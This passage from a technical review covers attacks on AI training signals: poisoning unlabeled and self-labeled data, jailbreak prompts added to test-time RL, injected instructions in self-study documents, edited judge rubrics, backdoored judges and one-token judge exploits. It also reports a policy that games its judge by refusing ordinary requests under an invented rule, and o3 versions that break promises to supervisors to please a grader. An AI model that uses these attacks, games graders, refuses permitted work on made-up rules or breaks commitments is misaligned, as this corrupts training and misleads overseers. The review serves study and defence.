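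*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker with large numbers of malformed and borderline answers before training begins. This can reveal ordinary bugs and some deliberate ones. It would not have stopped Guo and colleagues' attack, in which every answer that passed was correct.

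## Self-training without outside labels

The answer keys and test suites in the previous section came from outside the model. Most questions have no answer key, so developers also train models on pseudo-labels, which the models produce themselves. An attacker can then tamper only with the input, meaning the problems, prompts or documents on which a model trains itself. Research on image classifiers showed in 2021 that controlling a small part of the input can be enough to steer the model.

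### Poisoning images that have no labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labeled images and many more unlabeled ones, often collected from the internet. The classifier guesses a label for each unlabeled image and is then trained on its confident guesses as if a person had supplied them. One method uses a guess only if the classifier's confidence is at least 95%.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked this process without changing any labels. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a particular horse photo as a bird. The attacker finds a bird photo in the labeled set, then uploads the horse photo along with a series of blends that change gradually from bird to horse. The classifier first learns the labeled bird photo. It then predicts "bird" for the closest blend, and training reinforces that prediction.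 The next blend differs only slightly, so it gets the same label, and this continues along the series until the classifier labels the horse photo as a bird.

Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabeled data, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. For one common dataset, 0.1% is about 50 images. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy did not fall. Older, less accurate training methods mostly resisted the attack, and Carlini suggests that better methods are more vulnerable because they extract more from the unlabeled data. Extra labels protected some methods but not others. Increasing the number of labeled images from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's success against one method from five of eight trials to one, but against another method the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials with either number of labels.

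### Rewarding agreement

Language models can label their own answers by majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without the correct answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

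Training on its own majority votes raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen math model on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, from 12.9% to 40.2%. A model can also become more accurate than its initial majority vote, because the votes improve as the model does. On another competition set, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial vote.

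On AIME, the vote at first picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that this happened because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 12, and among ten responses the number 10 appears three times and seven other wrong numbers appear once each. The vote picks 10, but seven of the ten responses correctly get no reward. The 92% figure makes the rewards look somewhat better than they are, though. In this example, training makes only the three responses that end in 10 more likely, and all three are wrong.

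### Why more votes can make things worse

Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability 0.4 and its rival with probability 0.6. A vote of five picks the right answer only if at least three of the five responses contain it:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.4)^3(0.6)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.4)^4(0.6)+(0.4)^5\approx 0.32$$

With 65 votes, the right answer's chance of winning falls to about 5%. If the probabilities were reversed, the right answer would win 68% of the time with five votes and 95% with 65. Drawing more samples makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

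The extra votes also strengthen the training signal. Let W be the chance that an answer with probability p wins. If it wins, its reward is 1 higher than its rival's, and if it loses, 1 lower. Assuming for simplicity that the vote and the update use separate samples, the expected push on its logit under the plain policy gradient is

$$p(1-p)(2W-1).$$

For the right answer in the example, this is about −0.09 with five votes and −0.22 with 65.

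Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate a wrong favorite from bad luck in the sample. For a problem with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the majority in a finite sample differs from the most likely answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

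$$U=B+(1-2B)V.$$

If B is 0, the label is wrong only when the sample is unlucky. The probability of this, V, is at most exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²) with m votes, so it falls quickly as votes are added. If B is 1, only a lucky sample produces the right label, and U equals 1 − V. More votes then make the error more likely. In the example, V falls from 32% with five votes to 5% with 65, so U rises from 68% to 95%.

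Over a set of problems, the error rate therefore approaches the share on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Without outside labels, a developer generally can't measure that share, because a strong majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. In one run, a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025 until nearly all its responses to each problem agreed. Its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong throughout, and its accuracy fell to zero.

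Wang and colleagues propose gentler updates on problems where the vote is divided. Their method matched or beat the best of three existing ones in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it also collapsed on AIME 2025 with that model. The method restrains updates least where agreement is strongest, so it can do little about a planted answer that most samples share. It also stores the responses to a problem once they are unanimous and trains the model back toward them if a later vote disagrees. This step improved accuracy by about two points in one test, but it would presumably protect a unanimous false answer just as well.

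### What training on votes does over time

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that training converges on the model's initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely. They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with the majority. Training only strengthened the model's initial preference in 22 cases and changed whether its top answer was right in the other three.

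On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on votes at first worked about as well as training on true answers. Agreement among the votes then kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the same failure and suggests two preliminary remedies, stopping early or choosing problems by difficulty. Rewarding confidence directly failed in other ways. One such reward favored shorter and shorter answers, and two favored repetition.

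Models trained on 128 problems or fewer remained stable over 600 updates, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. When He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which the initial vote was almost always wrong, it still improved on two other math tests. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. If so, an attacker could entrench wrong answers to a few questions without causing a drop in general accuracy that would alert the developer.

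According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods of this kind still depend on how often an answer appears. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) tested an exception in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A language model turns each response's calculations into a program, and the response gets extra votes if the program's output matches its answer. If four of ten responses are right and only those four pass, the right answer wins once each verified vote counts for more than 1.5 ordinary ones. A small math model scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 with this method and 15.8% with plain voting, and the gains were smaller on easier tests. The method works by reintroducing an outside check, which an attacker can target.

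### Adding prompts to the test set

If a deployed model trains on the questions it receives, hostile users may supply some of its training prompts. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this with five small Qwen and Llama models. They added about 50 harmful requests to a set of competition math problems, equal to 60% of the number of problems. The requests came from three public collections of jailbreaks, one designed specifically against Llama-3-8B. A separate model then judged how often the trained models gave unsafe responses to other requests from the same collection.

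The table gives the rate of unsafe responses before and after training. The last column gives math accuracy before training, after ordinary test-time training, and after training with harmful requests mixed in (shown as a range over the three collections).

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama-specific jailbreaks | Math accuracy: before / ordinary / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 8.0 / 14.8 / 10.7–13.3 |
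| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 24.0 / 37.7 / 32.3–36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 6.2 / 10.8 / 1.2–6.1 |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 22.0 / 31.5 / 18.1–21.7 |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 6.5 / 14.0 / 0.0–9.0 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behavior is dominant. Where refusals dominated at the start, unsafe responses fell in 11 of 12 cases and stayed at 1% in the other. The added requests probably contributed little to one of those falls, since training on math alone cut the Llama 3B rate on WildJailbreak from 35% to 5%. The evidence that training amplifies compliance is weaker. Unsafe responses dominated at the start in only three cases. They became more common in one, barely changed in another and disappeared in the third.

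The researchers attribute the imbalance to refusals resembling one another. The program took the last token of each response as its "answer", and refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Because the vote counts these extracted answers, a minority behavior can win if its wording is uniform. This could also explain how a rate of 74% fell to zero. If 47 of 64 responses comply and 17 refuse, the refusals win as long as they share an ending and no other ending appears more than 16 times.

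In all 15 cases, math accuracy was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after ordinary test-time training, even though the mixed runs were longer to give the math problems equal time. The smallest differences may be noise. The Qwen models still finished above their starting accuracy, but the Llama models mostly finished below theirs. In the training logs, the models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems. One Llama model often called a problem a classic and answered 0.

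Adding 50 ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests had the opposite effect, making unsafe responses to JailbreakV-28k more common in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. The researchers suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more compliant in general. A hostile user could exploit this with prompts that no safety filter would flag, and honest users could cause the same harm by accident.

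A deliberate attack used prompts that joined a harmful request to a math problem and demanded answers to both, much as Guo and colleagues did with an answer key. A response that refuses is unlikely to contain the number that wins the vote, so the vote rewards compliance. In the strongest case, Llama 8B's unsafe responses on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and its math accuracy fell to 3.3%. Every training prompt in this test was part of the attack, though, and one user would control far fewer. When the requests came from a different collection, the same model's rate of unsafe responses rose only temporarily.

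Khattar and colleagues also tried a filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number. With the smallest Qwen model, the filter worked when they mixed plain harmful requests into the math set. It failed against the joined prompts because they lead the model to produce a number along with the harmful text.

### Questions and answers about documents

A model can also write its own training questions. To teach a model the contents of a document, developers have a language model read a passage, write questions about it and answer them from the same text. This is a form of context distillation, with the document as the extra text. Anyone who can edit the document can influence both the questions and the answers.

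In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three collections of documents. They scattered copies of a meaningless fragment through the text. The fragment resembled code left over from a badly cleaned web page and contained no instructions, but on average between 53% and 85% of the generated questions concerned it, depending on the collection. Because the documents were cut into overlapping passages, thirty copies were enough to put at least half of the fragment into most passages. Even a plain banner calling a paragraph important raised the share of questions about that paragraph from 25% to 36%.

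The researchers then placed a short instruction in the middle of each passage. On average, 88% of the answers followed it. Larger models were sometimes more likely to do so. When the task was to write a summary and the inserted instruction forbade summaries, the smallest Qwen model obeyed the instruction 26% of the time and the largest 95%.

Assigning each question to a particular sentence in advance reduced the share of questions about the fragment to between 17% and 53%. Deleting sentences that matched a list of suspicious keywords and patterns cut compliance with the inserted instructions from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all of the clean text. An attacker who knew the list could probably reword the instruction to evade the filter. Alimaskina and colleagues measured the training data but not a model trained on it, so it is unknown how much of the damage would survive training.

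### What an attacker needs

Voting is in one respect harder to exploit than a false label, because with two possible answers, a vote makes the target less likely if its probability starts below one half. The attacker therefore has to write prompts under which the target is already the more likely answer. With 65 votes, the formula above gives the strongest push when the target's probability is about 0.64. At one half, where Hillel and colleagues' thumbs-up attack gains most, the vote gives no push on average.

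On hard, open-ended questions, a planted answer needs a smaller share of the responses to win because the other answers are scattered. On AIME, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's responses, so a planted answer that appeared in a fifth of them could often win. The effect also has to transfer from the attacker's prompts to other people's. Khattar and colleagues showed this transfer for refusal and compliance in general but did not try to plant a specific false claim.

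When a model trains on questions it wrote itself, each answer goes into the training set as written, with no vote to filter it. An attacker therefore needs only a passage that the model will read and obey.

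## Constitutional AI and models that judge their own outputs

A model that obeys instructions it finds in a document will also follow its developer's rules for judging answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this ability to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any response as harmful. People still compared responses for helpfulness, but the guidance on harmlessness came from short written principles, 16 for each of two training stages, and a few worked examples.

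The first stage began with a helpful assistant that had not been trained to be harmless. The researchers gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. For each prompt, the assistant answered, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. As in context distillation, they left the criticisms and the instructions to rewrite out of the training examples. The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

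In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model, normally a pretrained one, read both responses along with one randomly chosen principle and judged which was less harmful. The label was the probability it gave each option, so a close comparison got probabilities near 50%. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

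| Step | Who writes the responses | What learns from them | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and rewriting | The helpful assistant | A pretrained model | No |
| Choosing between pairs | The fine-tuned model | The reward model | The pairs match the policy only at the start of reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | The current policy | The same policy | Yes |

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harmlessness. With too much training, the preferred assistant became overly harsh or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

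### From short principles to a long document

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them, but kept fixed rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviors. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses the constitution to produce training data: material that teaches the constitution itself, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't say how much of each Claude produces or whether the rankings still train a separate reward model.

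The rules can also end up in the model's weights. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its standing instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A mistake in such a document could therefore affect the model both through the text it learns and through the rankings it produces. The published constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude to comment on the draft, so a model can have some influence on the rules for its successors.

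An attacker could target the rules, the prompts, the judge or the text that the judge reads. In the 2022 method, outsiders had the most direct access to the prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harm, but models generated so many more that the crowdworkers' share was only about 6% by the reinforcement learning stage. A planted prompt would have had little direct influence on training, but it could have had more if the developers had used it as an example for the model that generated the other prompts.

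### One judge in place of many annotators

Replacing annotators with a model leaves an attacker fewer people to bribe, but makes every label depend on the same judge. Suppose the judge misapplies a rule on one kind of prompt, which makes up 2% of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, and labels the rest correctly. As in the earlier calculation for DPO, a share q of wrong labels leaves 1 − 2q of the push toward the better response. The table compares this error with independent errors across all prompts.

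| Type of error | Wrong labels in total | Wrong labels among the 3,657 affected prompts | Push toward the better response on those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% of labels | 3,657 | about 73 | 96% |
| Independent, 25% of labels | 45,708 | about 914 | 50% |
| One misread rule | 3,657 | 3,657 | −100% |

Although the judge with the misread rule is right 98% of the time overall, its labels train the model toward the wrong behavior on the prompts that rule covers. Labels from annotators who are wrong a quarter of the time still train the model toward the right behavior, only more weakly. If 40 annotators share the work equally, a single dishonest one could reverse 2.5% of the labels on those prompts, which would leave 95% of the training signal toward the right behavior. That annotator could do more by also writing the prompts and adding a trigger, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack.

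People's errors aren't always independent either, because one badly worded instruction can bias many annotators in the same direction. In an earlier project, Anthropic asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response. Bai and colleagues think this produced a lot of data favoring evasive answers, and the model trained on it became evasive.

Drawing a random principle for each comparison gives some protection against a faulty principle. If one of the 16 principles always produced the wrong label and the others always produced the right one, the net push toward the right label would still be 87.5% as strong as if all 16 were right. Bai and colleagues found that using many principles made the reward model more robust. But the same feedback model applies all 16, and many of them are similar, so a misconception in the model could affect every label.

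"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. If a reward model fits a label of probability t exactly, its scores for the two responses differ by log(t/(1 − t)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99% and 0.41 for one of 60%. The restriction therefore reduces the damage from a confident mistake, but the reward model still learns to score the worse response higher.

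Lambert cites later research in which the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. This split would help with a rule the model misapplies only if the affected comparisons looked hard, and they may not, because a model can misapply a rule with complete confidence.

### Tampering with the rules or the judge

Few published experiments seem to poison an AI-feedback pipeline directly and measure the damage to the trained model. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The attacker edits the judge's rubric, the written criteria for comparing responses, but can't change the judge, the prompts or the responses. The edited rubric must still do well on a benchmark that the developer uses to check the judge.

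The researchers had a language model rewrite the rubric repeatedly. They showed it the judge's real errors on the benchmark, but for the target data they showed it correct judgments labeled as errors. The rewriting model had no information about the false labels and edited the rubric to fix the errors it was given. The researchers kept the rubrics that passed the benchmark check and picked the one that did the most damage on the target data. The next table gives the judge's agreement with human labels under the original and edited rubrics. The last column shows how many points of the drop in agreement remained when three different judges voted.

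| Benchmark and target data | Benchmark, original / edited | Target, original / edited | Loss left after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% / 73.2% | 61.9% / 52.4% | 5.8 |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% / 72.1% | 59.1% / 54.5% | 4.1 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% / 70.6% | 82.6% / 54.7% | 25.7 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% / 69.1% | 69.8% / 62.7% | 7.0 |

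Voting helped little because the other judges used the same rubric and made many of the same mistakes. Human review of the rubrics wouldn't have exposed the attack either, since reviewers tended to prefer the edited versions. Some of the damage can also occur by accident. In the last row, tuning the rubric only to improve its benchmark score lost 4.7 of the 7.1 points.

Ding and colleagues then used the labels to train models with DPO. On the target data, the Llama model trained under the edited rubric won only 40% to 42% of comparisons against the one trained under the original, with another model as judge. The edited rubric also did harm on the harmlessness benchmark, although the judge's accuracy there had not fallen. After training only on that benchmark's prompts, the model trained under the edited rubric won 33.7% of comparisons there. Two judges with the same accuracy can make different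 mistakes, and a model trained on their labels will learn those mistakes.

An attacker could also poison the data that trains the judge. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data for a judge of paired responses raised the attack success rate to 98.8%. Success depended heavily on the trigger. In the strongest of three settings, a rare word worked 95% of the time, while triggers based on style or sentence structure worked at most 10%. The judge's ordinary accuracy in the rare-word test fell from 79% to 54%, which a developer would probably notice. These figures describe the judge's decisions, and a model trained on those decisions could be damaged less, as happened when PPO filtered out small amounts of poisoned data.

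### Text that persuades the judge

The judge takes the policy's response as input, so the response can manipulate the label. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. As in the case from Gupta and Joshi's review, the policy produced only opening phrases, and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted them.

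They then tested ten such strings, including a blank space and a single colon, on five sets of questions. The judges had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it.

| Judge | Average share of empty answers accepted | Highest share for any string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
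| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not safer. Asking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised its average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. The training set combined 160,000 ordinary examples with 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labeled as wrong. The retrained judge also rejected strings that were not in its training data, and its agreement with human graders stayed high.

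This defense covers answers with no content. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies can learn far more elaborate tricks. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller Qwen judges. Then they used GRPO to train policies against those judges.

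Some of the judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Policies trained against the direct judges earned almost perfect scores from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained against the best reasoning judges raised both scores, but at least one, a Llama policy, did so with a trick. The researchers read 100 of its responses and found the same pattern throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added praise for the refusal, written as though it came from someone else.

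The trick also worked on judges outside the training loop. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b failed to detect the pattern even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target it. Nobody had planted the behavior. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, as the two-response example predicts for a rare response with a high reward.

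Testing the judges on a fixed set of responses did not predict how policies trained against them would behave. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained against the two judges behaved very differently. On-policy training keeps changing the responses a judge sees, so a test on old responses can leave out the kinds it will score later in training.

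Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that instructs a model to put emojis in its responses, which disrupts how the judge splits words into tokens and makes harmful text seem more benign. An attacker who supplies prompts during training could presumably make such text more common among the rollouts, and the judge's mistakes would then reinforce it.

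### Judges that favor their relatives

Models also tend to favor their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a leaderboard judged by a version of GPT-4 with one based on human votes. The GPT-4 judge ranked itself one place higher than people did, and ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from a related model's output, an average of 1.33 places higher. These are small effects on a few models, so the researchers also ran a controlled test.

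The preference leakage study had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another. If a judge gives its own student (the copy trained on its answers) a 60% win rate and another judge gives that student 40%, the first figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The preference leakage score averages this excess over the two judges. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so judges don't always favor their own students.

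| Relation between the judge and the model that supplied the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Supplier had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognize their students' writing when asked, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the bias score for GPT and Gemini. The bias therefore seems to come largely from style.

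The score was only 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of responses for DPO and wrote none of the training text. This suggests that a judge passes on less of its style through labels than through examples, although the comparison isn't exact because the DPO runs started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written data. In constitutional AI, both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a general preference for that model's style would raise the judge's scores for both and mostly cancel out. Such a preference would matter more when a developer compares different models, or uses a related judge to check whether training has worked.

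### When the judge learns too

In constitutional AI, the feedback model stays fixed while the policy changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write responses and to judge them. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, scored them and was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The updated model then repeated the process. After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model outperformed Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on a leaderboard scored by a model. It also became better at judging responses.

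The method is on-policy at the start of each round, and the labels now depend on the policy too. An attacker who corrupts the model once could therefore affect both the answers and the scores in every later round. No experiment appears to have tested this, but a simplified version shows how an initial preference can grow. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes training in which the reward for a response is the log of its probability under the current model. If each round also penalizes movement away from that model, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

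$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log\pi_t(y)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With two responses and β = 1, each round squares the odds. A response that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. According to the paper's theory, a single update can fail if the starting model is weak, but repeated rounds make the result depend less on the starting model. In the two-response case, only the model's initial confidence becomes less important. A response that starts at 51% passes 99% after seven rounds, and one that starts at 60% does so after four. The response that starts ahead always approaches 100%, whether or not it is true, much as in training on majority votes.

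A judge that works from written criteria can correct some of these errors, but the policy can learn to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this happens when the judge stops improving while the policy continues to learn. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own judgments and trains on those grades. This could make the judge more consistent, but a misconception that affects the model's answers, judgments and grades alike would probably survive.

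The training signal can also weaken. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) shows that the preferred and rejected responses become more alike over the rounds, so the DPO gradient shrinks toward zero. The paper proposes taking rejected responses from the original model when those score lower, which makes the training partly off-policy again.

### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to act on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made what the grader rewards differ from what the developers want.

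They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
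|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version also had the larger gap in a test that tempted it to falsify reports. The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the results of contests between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and for Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15.

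These results suggest that someone could steer such a model with false information about its grader, without changing any labels. However, the experiments used a very large amount of this information. In the coding style tests, each copy trained on about 9,200 documents with no ordinary text mixed in, far more than an outsider could easily add to a developer's data.

The grader in the documents scored code, and nobody seems to have run the same test with a constitutional judge. If the result carries over, training a model on its constitution would not determine whether it follows the constitution or the judge that applies it. The difference would matter only where the judge misinterprets the constitution, because a model that had learned to score well with the judge would follow that misinterpretation.

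## Exposure bias: how errors build up along a response

A judge usually scores a whole response, but the model writes it one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In supervised training, the earlier tokens come from text that people or a stronger model wrote, while in use they come from the model itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. A model trained only on good text has not been trained to continue from its own mistakes, so one mistake can make the next more likely. On-policy training addresses this by having the model write its own text during training, so a labeler can respond to its mistakes.

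### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Robotics researchers studied the same problem in imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. The *state* is whatever the learner acts on at a given step. For a language model, it is the prompt plus everything written so far. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's errors can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

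$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of T comes from the T chances to make a mistake. The other comes from the steps that follow, since a mistake can lead to states the expert never visited and cause errors for the rest of the run.

Take an error rate of 1% per step over 50 steps. If the model never recovers from a mistake, its chance of being off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of steps off course is

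$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big)=50-99\,\big(1-0.99^{50}\big)\approx 10.9.$$

If it recovers after one step, the number is about 50 × 0.01, or 0.5. The table adds an intermediate case and a longer task.

| Chance of recovering at each later step | Steps off course out of 50 | Steps off course out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Doubling the length of a response more than triples the damage from errors if the model doesn't recover from them, but only doubles it if the model recovers immediately. Even a modest chance of recovery removes most of the damage.

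### Labeling the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking over at random steps.
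3. The expert labels every state in the new run with the correct action.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and return to step 2.

Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Under DAgger, the learner drifts to the edge and the expert shows it how to steer back.

If ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, the bound becomes

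$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon,$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. The proof starts with a run controlled entirely by the expert and hands over one more step at a time to the learner. Each handover changes one action, which differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε and then costs at most u. After T handovers, the learner controls the whole run. With u = 1, the worked example gives 0.5 again.

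This linear growth requires that the learner be able to recover from mistakes. If one mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The expert must also be available to label any state the learner reaches, and the learner must be able to achieve low error on those states. DAgger's guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward in every direction), which neural networks generally don't have. The guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT and applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

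Later theory shows that error in offline imitation doesn't always grow quadratically with length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes imitation with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner's model can represent the expert exactly, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with length. Without further assumptions, online methods such as DAgger can't improve on this. The older bound starts from a given error per step, while the new analysis bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run.

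A language model may not satisfy the second condition, especially when a small student copies a large teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that errors can again grow with length when the model can't represent its target. They also proved that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can fully avoid this, even in online imitation learning, so on-policy data alone doesn't guarantee a fix.

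### The evidence from language models

Early attempts to fix exposure bias mixed the model's own words into its training input. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced *scheduled sampling*, which randomly chooses at each token whether to give the model the true previous word or its own guess. Training starts mostly with true words and gradually shifts toward guesses. On image captioning, the method raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing some true words with random ones gave 29.2, so part of the gain probably came from training on corrupted input of any kind. Giving the model only its own guesses from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

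Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling has no expert to respond to the mistake. If the true caption begins "A dog runs" and the model guesses "big" after "A", the label for the next word is still "runs".

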